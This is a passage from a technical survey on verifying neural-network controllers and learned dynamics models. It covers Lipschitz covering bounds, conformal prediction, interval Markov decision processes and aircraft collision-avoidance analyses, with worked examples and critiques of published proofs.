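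This result would need two more steps before it could bound a surrogate's error. First, the proof would need a positive c, which the paper says the method can handle. The paper sets c = 0 for simplicity, which proves only that trajectories do not move apart, so errors could still add up without limit. Second, the proof would need an invariant set inside the certified box, because the pendulum can swing out of the box.

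### Between control updates

The system keeps moving between state readings, so a proof that checks the state only at those readings could miss a brief entry into an unsafe set.

Shen and Chou analyze each period in two stages. First, they bound the command as a linear function of the state at the time of the reading. Then they add the command to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero, and follow the system through many short time steps with Taylor models. The resulting sets cover every moment of the period and keep the link between the command and the state that produced it.

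A surrogate for the rate of change adds error throughout the period. If both loops held the same command for a time T, the error at the start of the period would grow by a factor of up to exp(LT), and the surrogate would add up to (ε/L)(exp(LT) − 1). For L = 1 and T = 0.1, the factor is 1.105 and the added error is 0.105ε. In practice the two controllers read slightly different states and issue different commands, which adds another term proportional to that starting error.

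### Controllers that act continuously

A controller that acts more often usually performs better but can be harder to verify. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) studied a controller that keeps an aircraft on a runway while it taxis at 5 meters per second. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each one. When the controller acted once a second, they could show that the aircraft would stay on the runway from 90% of the cells. When it acted 10 times a second, they could show this for 76% of the cells, and at 100 times a second they could show it for none.

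This probably happens because the computed reachable sets are loose, not because the control is worse. The aircraft moves at most 5 centimeters in a hundredth of a second, but the analysis rounds every reachable set out to whole cells. With an update every hundredth of a second, it can add this rounding 100 times per second of flight.

For a controller that acts continuously, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network in each cell with a linear function plus an uncertainty interval:

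1. Simulate the aircraft for one time step from random states in the cell.
2. Draw a region around the start and end states, and enlarge it by a safety margin.
3. Fit a linear function to the controller's output over this region, and use the largest differences from it as the uncertainty.
4. Put the linear function and its uncertainty into the equations of motion, and compute the reachable sets with CORA.
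5. Check that the sets stay inside the region throughout the time step. If they do not, enlarge the region and start again.

The last step is another containment check, because the linear function is valid only inside its region. The controller's response to the state is now part of the differential equation, so the analysis has no separate control updates. With this method, 84% of the cells passed.

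The result is not yet a proof because the uncertainty intervals came from samples. Proving the intervals requires answering a closeness query for the controller, which α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, could not settle for around 80% of the cells, even with a time limit of 12 hours for α,β-CROWN. Most of the remaining cells passed, but a few had counterexamples about 5% outside the intervals. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all the intervals by 10%, which lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%. This suggests that the result does not depend much on the exact intervals, but the wider intervals are also unproven for most cells.

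## Bounding the model error from data when there is no formula

For the taxiing aircraft, the unproven part was the controller, and a verifier could attempt a proof because it had the network's weights. Often, though, the transition function f is unknown. Engineers may have only measurements of a machine, or a simulator whose code solvers can't analyze. A solver then can't answer a closeness query, so the error bound ε has to come from samples of f and an assumption about how f behaves between them.

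### Why samples alone prove nothing

Suppose engineers measure f in the running example at 50 states: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99. They compare the results with the surrogate N and find a largest error of 0.03125. A system that equals x²/2 everywhere except for a spike of height 1 between 0.61 and 0.63 would give the same measurements, but the surrogate would be wrong by almost 1 at the top of the spike. As in the opening section, more samples cannot rule out such spikes.

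A known Lipschitz constant rules the spike out. If L_f = 1, f can change by at most 0.01 between a sample and a state 0.01 away, whereas the spike has a slope of about 100. Given such a constant, we can prove an error bound for every state in X from finitely many samples.

We can instead assume that future states will come from the same probability distribution as the samples. This does not rule out the spike, but it limits how often the system is likely to land on it. Under this assumption, conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a stated probability.

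### Covering the region with samples

Let x be any state in X and xᵢ the nearest sample, at a distance of at most r. Then

f(x) − N(x) = [f(x) − f(xᵢ)] + [f(xᵢ) − N(xᵢ)] + [N(xᵢ) − N(x)].

The first bracket is at most L_f·r, the middle one is the measured error at the sample, and the last is at most L_N·r, where L_N is the surrogate's Lipschitz constant. The error at x is therefore at most the error at the nearest sample plus (L_f + L_N)·r.

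In the running example, every state in X is within 0.01 of one of the 50 samples. With L_f = 1 and L_N = 0.75, the error is at most 0.03125 + 0.0175, or about 0.049, everywhere on X. Adding the two constants overestimates how fast the error can change, because f and N mostly rise together. The difference f − N has a Lipschitz constant of 0.25, which lowers the bound to 0.034.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. Suppose L_f + L_N = 2 and the engineers allow 0.02 for the gaps between samples. Then r is 0.01, and each sample covers a box 0.02 wide. A unit square needs 50² = 2,500 samples, and a six-dimensional unit cube needs 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion. If the constants are defined for straight-line distance, the corners of each box are farther than r from its sample, so the boxes must be smaller and the six-dimensional count rises to about 3.4 trillion.

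A smaller constant greatly reduces the number of samples needed. If the constant for f − N were 0.5 instead of 2, 13 samples per axis would be enough, or 4.8 million for the whole cube.

### Lyapunov control of unknown systems

Zhou and colleagues bounded the model error in their Lyapunov proofs with a covering bound. They assumed that L_f is known, computed L_N from the network's weights, and took the largest error over all samples. The proof works if the bound is below β/M, where β is the margin in the Lyapunov condition and M is the largest slope of V. They tested the method on three simulated systems: an oscillator without a controller, a unicycle following a circular path, and an inverted pendulum. The table shows the two systems with controllers.

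| | Unicycle | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| L_f | 45 | 33.2 |
| L_N | 108 | 634 |
| Distance to the nearest sample, r | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Resulting error bound | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| Largest error the proof allows, β/M | 0.0226 | 0.0392 |

Both bounds pass, but only just. For the unicycle, r could be at most 2% larger.

The samples were probably not this dense. The unicycle has two state variables, in a disc of radius 0.8, and one control between −5 and 5. Covering that region with balls of radius 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 trillion samples. Zhou and colleagues give a sample count only for the oscillator, which needed nine million points in two dimensions. They also sampled at random, which leaves larger gaps than a regular grid. The unicycle's r is therefore probably too small, which would leave its error bound unproven.

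The values of L_f also came from the systems' equations, which would not be available for a truly unknown system. Zhou and colleagues later used those equations to check their three Lyapunov functions, and all were valid. They list noisy measurements and higher-dimensional systems as open problems.

### Limiting the surrogate's Lipschitz constant

The pendulum's surrogate was about 19 times as steep as the pendulum's true dynamics, which accounts for most of its error bound. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid this by fixing L_N before training. They build each hidden layer from a formula that keeps it from stretching distances, whatever the trained weights are, and then scale the output by a chosen constant.

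On a linear system with two state variables, these networks and ordinary ones both had a mean squared error of 0.0054 on test data. But the ordinary networks had an average L_N of 18.9 and a covering bound of 2.36. With L_N fixed at 2.01, the bound fell to 0.51. For the friction in a two-link robot arm, it fell from 4.11 to 0.83. The improvement was much smaller for an oscillator (from 1.10 to 0.90), where the ordinary networks were not very steep to begin with.

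A smaller L_N also makes the error bound grow more slowly over time. With the linear system's figures, the continuous-time formula (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1) gives an error bound after one time unit of 1.6 for the limited network and about 20 million for the ordinary one.

These bounds still depend on L_f, which Wei and colleagues estimated from the slopes between data points. They acknowledge that this assumes the points are dense enough. They also treated noisy measurements as exact when computing the bounds.

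### An estimated Lipschitz constant is not a proved bound

L_f is at least as large as the steepest slope between any two samples. In the running example, the steepest slope among the 50 samples is 0.98, slightly below the true L_f of 1. For the system with the spike, the samples also give 0.98, but the true L_f is about 100.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that samples from part of a region can bound the largest slope only from below. The estimator in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) is the smallest constant consistent with the data, and it reaches the true value only in the limit of infinitely many samples. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows.

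Some methods attach a probability to the estimated constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses a result that requires (1/p)·ln(1/q) random samples for confidence 1 − q that the constant holds for all but a fraction p of pairs of states. For example, 461 samples give 99% confidence that it holds for all but 1% of pairs, but a narrow spike can lie entirely within that 1%.

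*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) uses four Lipschitz constants in its stability proof and calculates three of them. The fourth belongs to the unknown dynamics, and the paper argues that assuming a valid bound for it is not too restrictive. That may be reasonable for a well-understood machine, but the certificate is then no more reliable than the assumed bound.

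An example in Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, shows how much can depend on it. They train a Lyapunov function to prove that trajectories with the same inputs converge, and they check its conditions directly on samples of the real system, without a surrogate. Each condition must hold with some room to spare at every sample. If η is the worst value at any sample (negative when all conditions hold) and L is a Lipschitz constant for the conditions, the proof requires

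η + L·r ≤ 0.

For an electric motor, they estimated the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics at 0.048, which gave L = 1.4962. With η = −0.01 and r = 0.004, η + Lr is −0.004, so the test passes. But the equations printed for the motor have a Lipschitz constant of about 0.9, which makes L about 2.7 and η + Lr slightly above zero, so the test fails. This calculation therefore does not prove that the motor is stable, although it is.

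The other system Basu and colleagues tested contains √x on a range that starts at 0. They estimated the system's Lipschitz constant at 1, although √x has no Lipschitz constant on that range.

### Trusted domains

Covering a whole region is often unnecessary if a planner can keep the system close to the data. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth and colleagues define the trusted domain as all pairs of state and action within a distance r of a training point. No pair in the domain is more than r from a sample, so the error there is at most

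ε = L·r + e,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f − N and e is the largest error at a training point. The number of samples no longer has to grow exponentially with the dimension, but the planner can only go where there are data.

For containment, the planner must also keep each point at least ε from the edge of the domain. This is easy to check if L is below 1, because r can then be larger than ε. Any point within r − ε of a training point is then safe to use. With the running example's values of L = 0.25 and e = 0.03125, choosing r = 0.1 gives ε = 0.056, so the planner could use any state within about 0.044 of a training point.

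Errors do not accumulate along the plan because, at every step, the controller measures the real state and calculates the action that would take the surrogate exactly to the next planned state. The real system ends up within ε of that state, and the controller corrects again. This requires at least as many controls as state variables, which many machines don't have. A typical quadrotor has 12 state variables and four rotors, so Knuth and colleagues tested a simplified one with six state variables and six controls.

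The method estimates L by drawing many batches of random pairs of points and keeping the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these slopes, takes that upper end as the estimate, and adds a margin so that the result is at least the true L with a probability of 97.5%. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the surrogate, so the overall probability is 0.975³, or about 93%. This probability applies to the whole run, not to each step separately.

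But the theory behind the fit is exact only for infinitely large batches. A statistical test can reject a poor fit, but passing it does not prove that the fit is good.

The table compares the method with an ordinary planner that ignores model error. The tracking error is the largest distance between the real and planned states.

| System | Samples | ε | Worst tracking error, trusted domain | Worst tracking error, ordinary planner |
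|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 10 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 2,750 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The real tracking error stayed below ε in every case. In a separate test, the arm moved around a table 20 times without a collision, with a worst error of 0.107 against a bound of 0.111. The bound is fairly tight there, so a slightly low estimate of L could have made it wrong. The collision check for the arm used random samples of nearby positions, so it did not prove that the arm would avoid collisions.

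### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction needs no Lipschitz constant. It does not bound the error at every state, but it gives a threshold that the error on a new trajectory will probably not exceed. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect n new trajectories, called the calibration set, under the same conditions in which the system will later run.
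3. Give each trajectory a score, such as the largest prediction error at any step.
4. Choose the accepted failure rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The score of the next trajectory is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, so its score is equally likely to take any position among all n + 1 scores. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, q is the 96th smallest score, and the probability is at least 96/101, or just over 95%.

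The argument does not depend on the number of state variables or on the surrogate's quality. A poor surrogate only makes q larger.

The guarantee may not bound the error on the spike. If each calibration point is one random state from X, about 2% of the points fall on the spike, and the 95% threshold would usually be about 0.031, the same as without the spike. This threshold is correct because a 2% failure rate is within the accepted 5%, but a single visit to the spike could still be dangerous.

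The 95% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but a safety case has only one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration trajectories, the true coverage falls below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets.

A higher threshold fixes this. Suppose the engineers use the second-largest of the 100 scores. Coverage is below 95% only if at most one of the 100 trajectories was among the worst 5%, and the chance of that is

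0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037.

They can then be more than 95% confident that coverage is at least 95%. Such two-level statements are called PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantees. If the threshold is the largest score from n trajectories, the chance that coverage falls below 95% is 0.95ⁿ, so 59 trajectories are enough for the same confidence.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares conformal prediction with two other ways to get a PAC guarantee. The holdout method counts how many fresh trajectories leave a finished set, while scenario optimization fits the set and derives its guarantee from the same samples. The paper generally recommends one of these two over conformal prediction because they bound the true failure rate directly. It finds conformal prediction useful for repairing a poor set when average coverage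 is enough.

### Two methods that combine it with reachability

Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to training trajectories and use it to predict each calibration trajectory from its starting state and the actions applied. Each calibration trajectory's score is its largest prediction error at any step, in standard deviations. They then compute the model's reachable sets for all permitted starting states and actions, and enlarge each set by q standard deviations in every direction. Because each score covers a whole trajectory, longer trajectories do not require a larger calibration set.

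The test used a five-dimensional linear system over five steps, with 100 calibration trajectories, and was repeated 1,000 times with new calibration data. In only 3.7% of the repetitions, fewer than 95% of the test trajectories had a score of at most q, as the theory predicts. An older data-driven method that was given the true noise limits produced sets with 2.6 times the volume of the conformal sets for one type of noise and 47 million times for another. But the older method covers every possible noise sequence, while the conformal sets only have to cover 95% of trajectories.

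For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate linear model with an offset for each time step. On a two-dimensional system with square roots, which has no Lipschitz constant, the sets contained 99.96% of test trajectories.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use a neural network for the dynamics and train the controller to make its own safety easier to verify. From 1,000 calibration trajectories, they compute how far the real state may be from the predicted one at each step. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they then check whether the predicted trajectory, widened by these distances, stays out of the unsafe set. If v is the fraction that pass, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

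(v − 0.03) · 0.9 · 0.95.

The 0.03 allows for having checked only 2,000 starting states, 0.9 is the conformal coverage, and 0.95 is the confidence in the count. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.83. Checking more starting states and using a stricter coverage level would raise the bound.

The experiments covered seven control tasks, including quadrotors and a simulated car with 72 observed variables. For a cart balancing a pole, the proposed method's controller had a high safety bound for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five other training methods gave a useful bound beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods did equally well on some quadrotor tasks, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the drone almost still.

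The proof has a gap. The factor of 0.9 assumes 90% coverage from every starting state, but split conformal prediction gives 90% only on average over starting states, so the failures could be concentrated among those that passed the check. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 would allow for this. The two results differ by less than half a percentage point if every starting state passes, but by about five points if only half do.

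### When a new controller changes the states visited

Both guarantees apply to new trajectories that arise in the same way as the calibration data. A new controller can break this condition because it takes the system to different states.

Suppose the calibration data for the running example came from an older controller that held the state between 0.48 and 0.52. The surrogate is accurate there, so the threshold would be at most 0.0048. Under the controller π, the state settles near 0.177, where the surrogate's error is 0.0286. The error would then be about six times the threshold at every step, despite the 95% guarantee.

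How much coverage drops depends on what the engineers calibrate. Huang and colleagues compared their method, which calibrates the prediction errors, with two others that calibrate the positions of the states. One measures how far the states lie outside the model's reachable sets, and the other draws boxes around the observed states. The table shows the percentage of test trajectories that stayed inside the sets.

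| Change after calibration | Prediction errors | Distance from model's sets | Boxes around states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starting states at the corners of the permitted set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| New feedback controller | 100 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and a constant extreme action | 100 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

Calibrating prediction errors works better because the model receives the actual starting state and actions as inputs. With a perfect linear model, the remaining error would come only from noise, which does not depend on the controller. However, the resulting sets have about six times the volume of the other two.

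With an imperfect model, some of the error still depends on where the controller takes the system. Huang and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, adding 2ρ to the threshold restores the guarantee for every controller whose actions stay within the permitted range. Here ρ bounds the part of the score that comes from model error. The factor of 2 is needed because model error may have lowered the calibration scores by up to ρ and may raise the new score by up to ρ.

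They leave finding ρ from data to future work. Until someone finds it, the high coverage under new controllers is an experimental result for one linear system. Finding ρ also requires a bound on the model error for all permitted starting states and actions, which is the original problem.

The other option is to recalibrate with the new controller. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real machine it means running a controller that nobody has yet shown is safe. A covering bound that includes the actions as inputs avoids this, as long as the new controller stays within the covered region.

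## Computing safety probabilities when the dynamics are random

Gusts of wind and human reactions make a machine's next state partly random. Reachability analysis can model this randomness as a disturbance with known limits, but Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) note in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* that a system then counts as unsafe however small the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Gaussian noise has no limits, so every state is reachable. For systems with random dynamics, verifiers instead bound the probability that the loop stays safe by replacing the continuous system with a finite one whose states are cells of the original state space.

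### Interval Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of moving to every other state. If the states are cells, one number per move is not enough, because the chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) gives a range instead. It consists of:

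- a finite set of states, one for each cell and one for everything outside the region of interest
- a finite set of actions
- a lower bound P_low(q, a, q′) and an upper bound P_up(q, a, q′) on the probability of moving from q to q′ under action a

For each cell q and action a, the lower bounds on the transition probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, and the bounds must hold for every point x in q. The system can never return from the outside state, so leaving the region counts as a failure and containment needs no separate proof. If the controller is fixed, there is no choice of action and the IMDP becomes an interval Markov chain, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains.

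### One transition in the running example

Suppose the loop now has noise v, uniform on [−0.1, 0.1], so that x′ = x²/2 + π(x) + v. Let m = N(x) + π(x), where the surrogate N(x) replaces x²/2. The next state is then uniform on [m − 0.1, m + 0.1]. The probability that it lands in the cell [0.25, 0.5] is the length of the overlap between these two intervals divided by 0.2.

From the source cell [0.5, 1], m ranges from 0.125 to 0.5. At m = 0.125 the next state is at most 0.225, so the chance is 0. At m = 0.375 the chance is 1. The interval for the chance is therefore [0, 1], which is uninformative.

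For states in the much smaller cell [0.8, 0.85], m lies between 0.35 and 0.3875. The next state is always between 0.25 and 0.4875, so the surrogate loop moves to the target cell with probability 1.

This is false for the real system. From x = 0.8, the real next state lies between 0.22 and 0.42, and it misses the target 15% of the time. To cover the real system, we have to widen the range of m by the error bound ε = 1/32 on each side, to [0.319, 0.419]. When m is at the lower end, the lowest 0.031 of the next state's range falls below 0.25, so the chance of reaching the target is 1 − 0.031/0.2 = 0.844. The probability interval becomes [0.844, 1], which contains the true probability of 0.85.

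### Dynamic programming on the cells

Let p_k(q) be a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for k steps from any state in cell q. We set p₀ to 1 for safe cells and 0 for unsafe ones, and then compute

p_{k+1}(q) = max over a of min over γ of Σ γ(q′)·p_k(q′)

for each safe cell, while unsafe cells keep the value 0. Here γ can be any probability distribution that respects the intervals. The minimum assumes the worst distribution, and *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that this choice may differ at every visit to the same cell. Finding the minimum is easy. We first give each cell its lower bound, then assign the remaining probability to the cells with the smallest p_k, up to their upper bounds.

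In the running example, suppose states below 0.05 are unsafe and the safe cells are [0.05, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. All the intervals include the error of 1/32.

- **One step:** From [0.05, 0.25], the next state is always above 0.05, so p₁ = 1. From the other two cells, m can be as low as 0.094, which puts 28.1% of the noise range below 0.05. For these cells p₁ = 0.719.
- **Two steps:** From [0.05, 0.25], the chance of moving to [0.25, 0.5] lies between 0.031 and 0.594, and otherwise the state stays in the same cell. The worst case is p₂ = 0.406·1 + 0.594·0.719 = 0.833.

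The real probability of staying safe for two steps is at least 0.993 from every state in [0.05, 0.25]. Much of the gap between the computed bound and the real probability comes from using such large cells, but leaving out the surrogate's error would be unsound. The surrogate loop can't fall below 0.05 within two steps from this cell, so with small enough cells the calculation would return a safety probability of exactly 1, even though the real system fails about six times in a thousand when it starts at 0.05.

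### IMDPs for neural dynamics models

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build IMDPs for systems of the form

x_{k+1} = f_a(x_k) + v_k,

where each action a has its own trained network f_a and v_k is Gaussian noise. An action can stand for a whole feedback controller, so the method chooses when to switch between controllers.

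For each cell, two linear functions bound the network from below and above. Their values at the cell's corners define a convex region that contains every possible mean of the next state. A change of coordinates makes the noise independent in each direction with variance 1, so the probability of landing in a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. The logarithm of this product is a concave function of the mean, so its smallest value over the convex region is at a corner, and standard convex optimization finds the largest.

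Solving a separate optimization problem for each pair of cells would take too long, so the usual approach is to draw a box around the region. Along each axis, the probability is highest at the point of the box nearest the target's center and lowest at the point farthest from it. The same rule works for the uniform noise in the running example. With m in [0.319, 0.419] and a target centered at 0.375, the farthest point is 0.319, which gives a minimum probability of 0.844.

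They start with large cells and repeatedly split those with the highest score,

(p_up(q) − p_low(q)) · Σ [P_up(q′, a, q) − P_low(q′, a, q)],

where p_low and p_up bound the probability of meeting the specification and the sum covers all cells q′ and actions a. A cell scores highly if its own result is uncertain and the transitions into it are uncertain too. The method cuts the cell along the side that the network's linear bounds stretch most.

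| System | State variables | Network | Final cells | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 3 layers of 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car passing an obstacle | 3 | 4 layers of 50 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Larger test system | 5 | 5 layers of 100 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

The car must reach a target area without hitting the obstacle and can switch between seven steering controllers. Refinement put small cells around the obstacle's corners and left the others large, so it needed about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. In the five-variable system, 15,000 cells amount to fewer than seven intervals per axis.

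Adams and colleagues report that, for much of the five-variable region, the system almost always or almost never meets its specification. This is hard to reconcile with the noise they list. Three of the variables must stay between −0.4 and 0.4, and if the listed 0.05 is a variance, the probability that they do so for one step is at most about 0.80. The 0.05 may instead be a standard deviation.

### From the neural model to the real system

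Adams and colleagues prove their theorem for the network plus its assumed noise. They trained the networks on data from nonlinear systems but did not bound the networks' errors, so the probabilities are not guaranteed to hold for those systems.

The missing term is the same ε as in the running example. If the network is within ε of the true function everywhere in the region, the real mean lies in the computed set enlarged by ε on every side. This enlargement must come before the change of coordinates, and the transition bounds must use the larger set. The real noise must also have the assumed distribution, since ε covers only errors in the mean.

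The effect of the surrogate's error ε on the transition probabilities depends on its size relative to the noise. Moving the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ by ε changes the probability beyond any fixed point by at most about 0.4·ε/σ. An error of a tenth of σ can therefore change a transition probability by up to 0.04 for each edge of the target cell that affects it, and a system with very little noise needs a more accurate surrogate.

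In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) prove that any lower bound computed on the finite model also holds for the real system under the corresponding controller, if the model meets a general condition. For each cell, each action and each point x in the cell, the real system's transition probabilities from x must form one of the distributions that the finite model allows.

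Without noise, the intervals reduce to yes or no. *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models* (Yang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) records a transition whenever the network's output set for one cell touches another. It also proves that a transition holds for the true function if the output set lies inside the target cell with the same margin of ε as in a containment proof. In the running example without noise, the surrogate takes [0.8, 0.85] to [0.35, 0.3875], which is at least 0.1 from the edges of [0.25, 0.5], so the real system makes this transition too. A safety proof also has to include every transition the real system might make, which means enlarging the output set by ε before checking which cells it touches.

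Other researchers included the learning error from the start by using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) includes the distance between the learned model and the true system in the transition bounds. The bound on this distance holds with a stated probability, and *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) derives limits for the constants in that bound. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, partly because its authors considered formal error bounds for neural dynamics models an open problem. The cell-by-cell certificates of 2025 provide such bounds when f is known.

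### A neural controller for avoiding aircraft

Katz and colleagues studied a neural controller with known but random dynamics. They tested VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely based on the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. It gives a pilot one of nine advisories, which say to climb, to descend or to do neither. The state contains the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. Each previous advisory has its own network, with five layers of 25 neurons. A near collision occurs when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

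The method first finds out which advisories are possible in each cell:

1. Run the network at the corners of the cell.
2. If the corners give different advisories, split the cell without calling a verifier, and cut only along the axes on which neighboring corners disagree.
3. If they all agree, ask the verifier ReluVal which advisories can occur anywhere in the cell. Split the cell if there are several.
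4. Stop splitting when a cell reaches the minimum size.

Checking the corners avoids many calls to the verifier. With this check, the method took 656 seconds on the full problem, compared with 2,500 seconds when it ignored the corners and cut every axis. Katz and colleagues estimated that a uniform grid would take 16,000 seconds.

They then bound the probability of a near collision from each cell c by repeating

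P(c) = max over a of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ of P(c′),

where a is any advisory possible in the cell. Each advisory has a few random outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, and c′ is any cell that outcome i could lead to. The formula gives all the probability of an outcome to the most dangerous of these cells. If the possible next cells have very different values of P, the bound is likely to be loose, so the method splits the cell during the calculation. It also splits a cell if its possible advisories lead to very different probabilities.

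The table shows the effect when the intruder descends at a fixed 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest bound among all cells 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound on near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
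| Next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| The same, and advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid made of the smallest cells would have had 236 million cells. Most of the improvement came from splitting cells whose next cells differed. Also splitting on the advisories took four times as long and improved the result only slightly, probably because the initial partition had already dealt with most cells that allow several advisories.

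For the full problem, the bound on collision probability was 0.0605 and took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. It applies to the worst starting cell, where both aircraft are descending fast, and is not an average collision rate. In the cases that Katz and colleagues compared with simulations, the bounds were close to the simulated probabilities but never below them.

The guarantee holds for their model of the aircraft, which includes a short delay and assumes that the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. There is no surrogate and therefore no ε, but the assumed probabilities may be wrong. Replacing them with intervals would extend the guarantee to a range of pilots.

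### Tighter models than intervals

Katz and colleagues' formula assigns a fixed probability to a group of cells and then picks the worst cell in the group. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) develops this idea for general noise and proves that it gives bounds at least as tight as an IMDP's.

Intervals on the probability of each cell lose information about groups of cells. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the noise range has five equally likely parts, and each part takes the system into one of two neighboring cells. Part 5 always leads to cell 5 or cell 6, so together these two have a probability of at least 0.2. But neither cell is guaranteed any probability by itself, so each has a lower bound of 0, and an IMDP allows a distribution in which the system never enters either cell. Their set-valued model keeps the lower bound of 0.2 for the pair.

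The next table gives the average guaranteed probability of reaching a goal safely, or of staying within limits in the case of the rooms.

| System | Cells | IMDP | Set-valued model | Simulation, set-valued model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 0.645 | 0.923 | 0.999 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.909 |
| Temperatures in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

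The improvement is large, but the dynamic programming took 24 minutes instead of seven on the three-variable unicycle. These tests used known dynamics. The method accepts any set that contains the possible next states, so it should also work with a surrogate whose output sets are enlarged by ε.

### Transition probabilities straight from data

Nazeri and colleagues work without a surrogate, observing noisy transitions of an unknown system and using a known Lipschitz constant to extend each observation to the whole source cell. Suppose the running example, whose Lipschitz constant on X is 1, moves from 0.82 to 0.40. No state in the source cell [0.8, 0.85] is more than 0.03 from 0.82, so with the same noise every state in the cell would have moved into [0.37, 0.43]. This range lies inside the target [0.25, 0.5], so the observation counts towards both the lower and the upper bound. A move from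 0.82 to 0.26 gives [0.23, 0.29], which only partly overlaps the target, so that observation counts only towards the upper bound. They then use a standard confidence interval for proportions to turn the two counts into probability bounds.

An earlier method, *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), estimates an interval for every pair of cells. Nazeri and colleagues estimate one for each coordinate separately and multiply the results, which requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent. For n coordinates with κ intervals each, this reduces the number of stored bounds per action from 2κ²ⁿ to 2nκⁿ⁺¹. In tests where both methods stored their models in sparse form, the saving was smaller than these formulas suggest. For a robot with four state variables, memory use fell from 80 gigabytes to 3.4.

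The table shows the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal, with an overall confidence of 95%.

| System | Samples per cell and action | Pairs of cells | Separate coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Planar robot, 4 variables | 1,000 | out of memory | 0.502 |
| Planar robot, 4 variables | 25,000 | out of memory | 0.868 |

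These are guarantees about the sampled system itself, provided that the Lipschitz constants are correct and the noise is independent. But the unicycle has 125,000 cells and nine actions, so taking 25,000 samples for each combination requires about 28 billion transitions. That is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a real vehicle.

*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of a known Lipschitz constant. The tradeoff is that its results are meant only to converge as the amount of data grows, which is weaker than a stated confidence for a finite data set.

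## Verifying controllers that act on camera images

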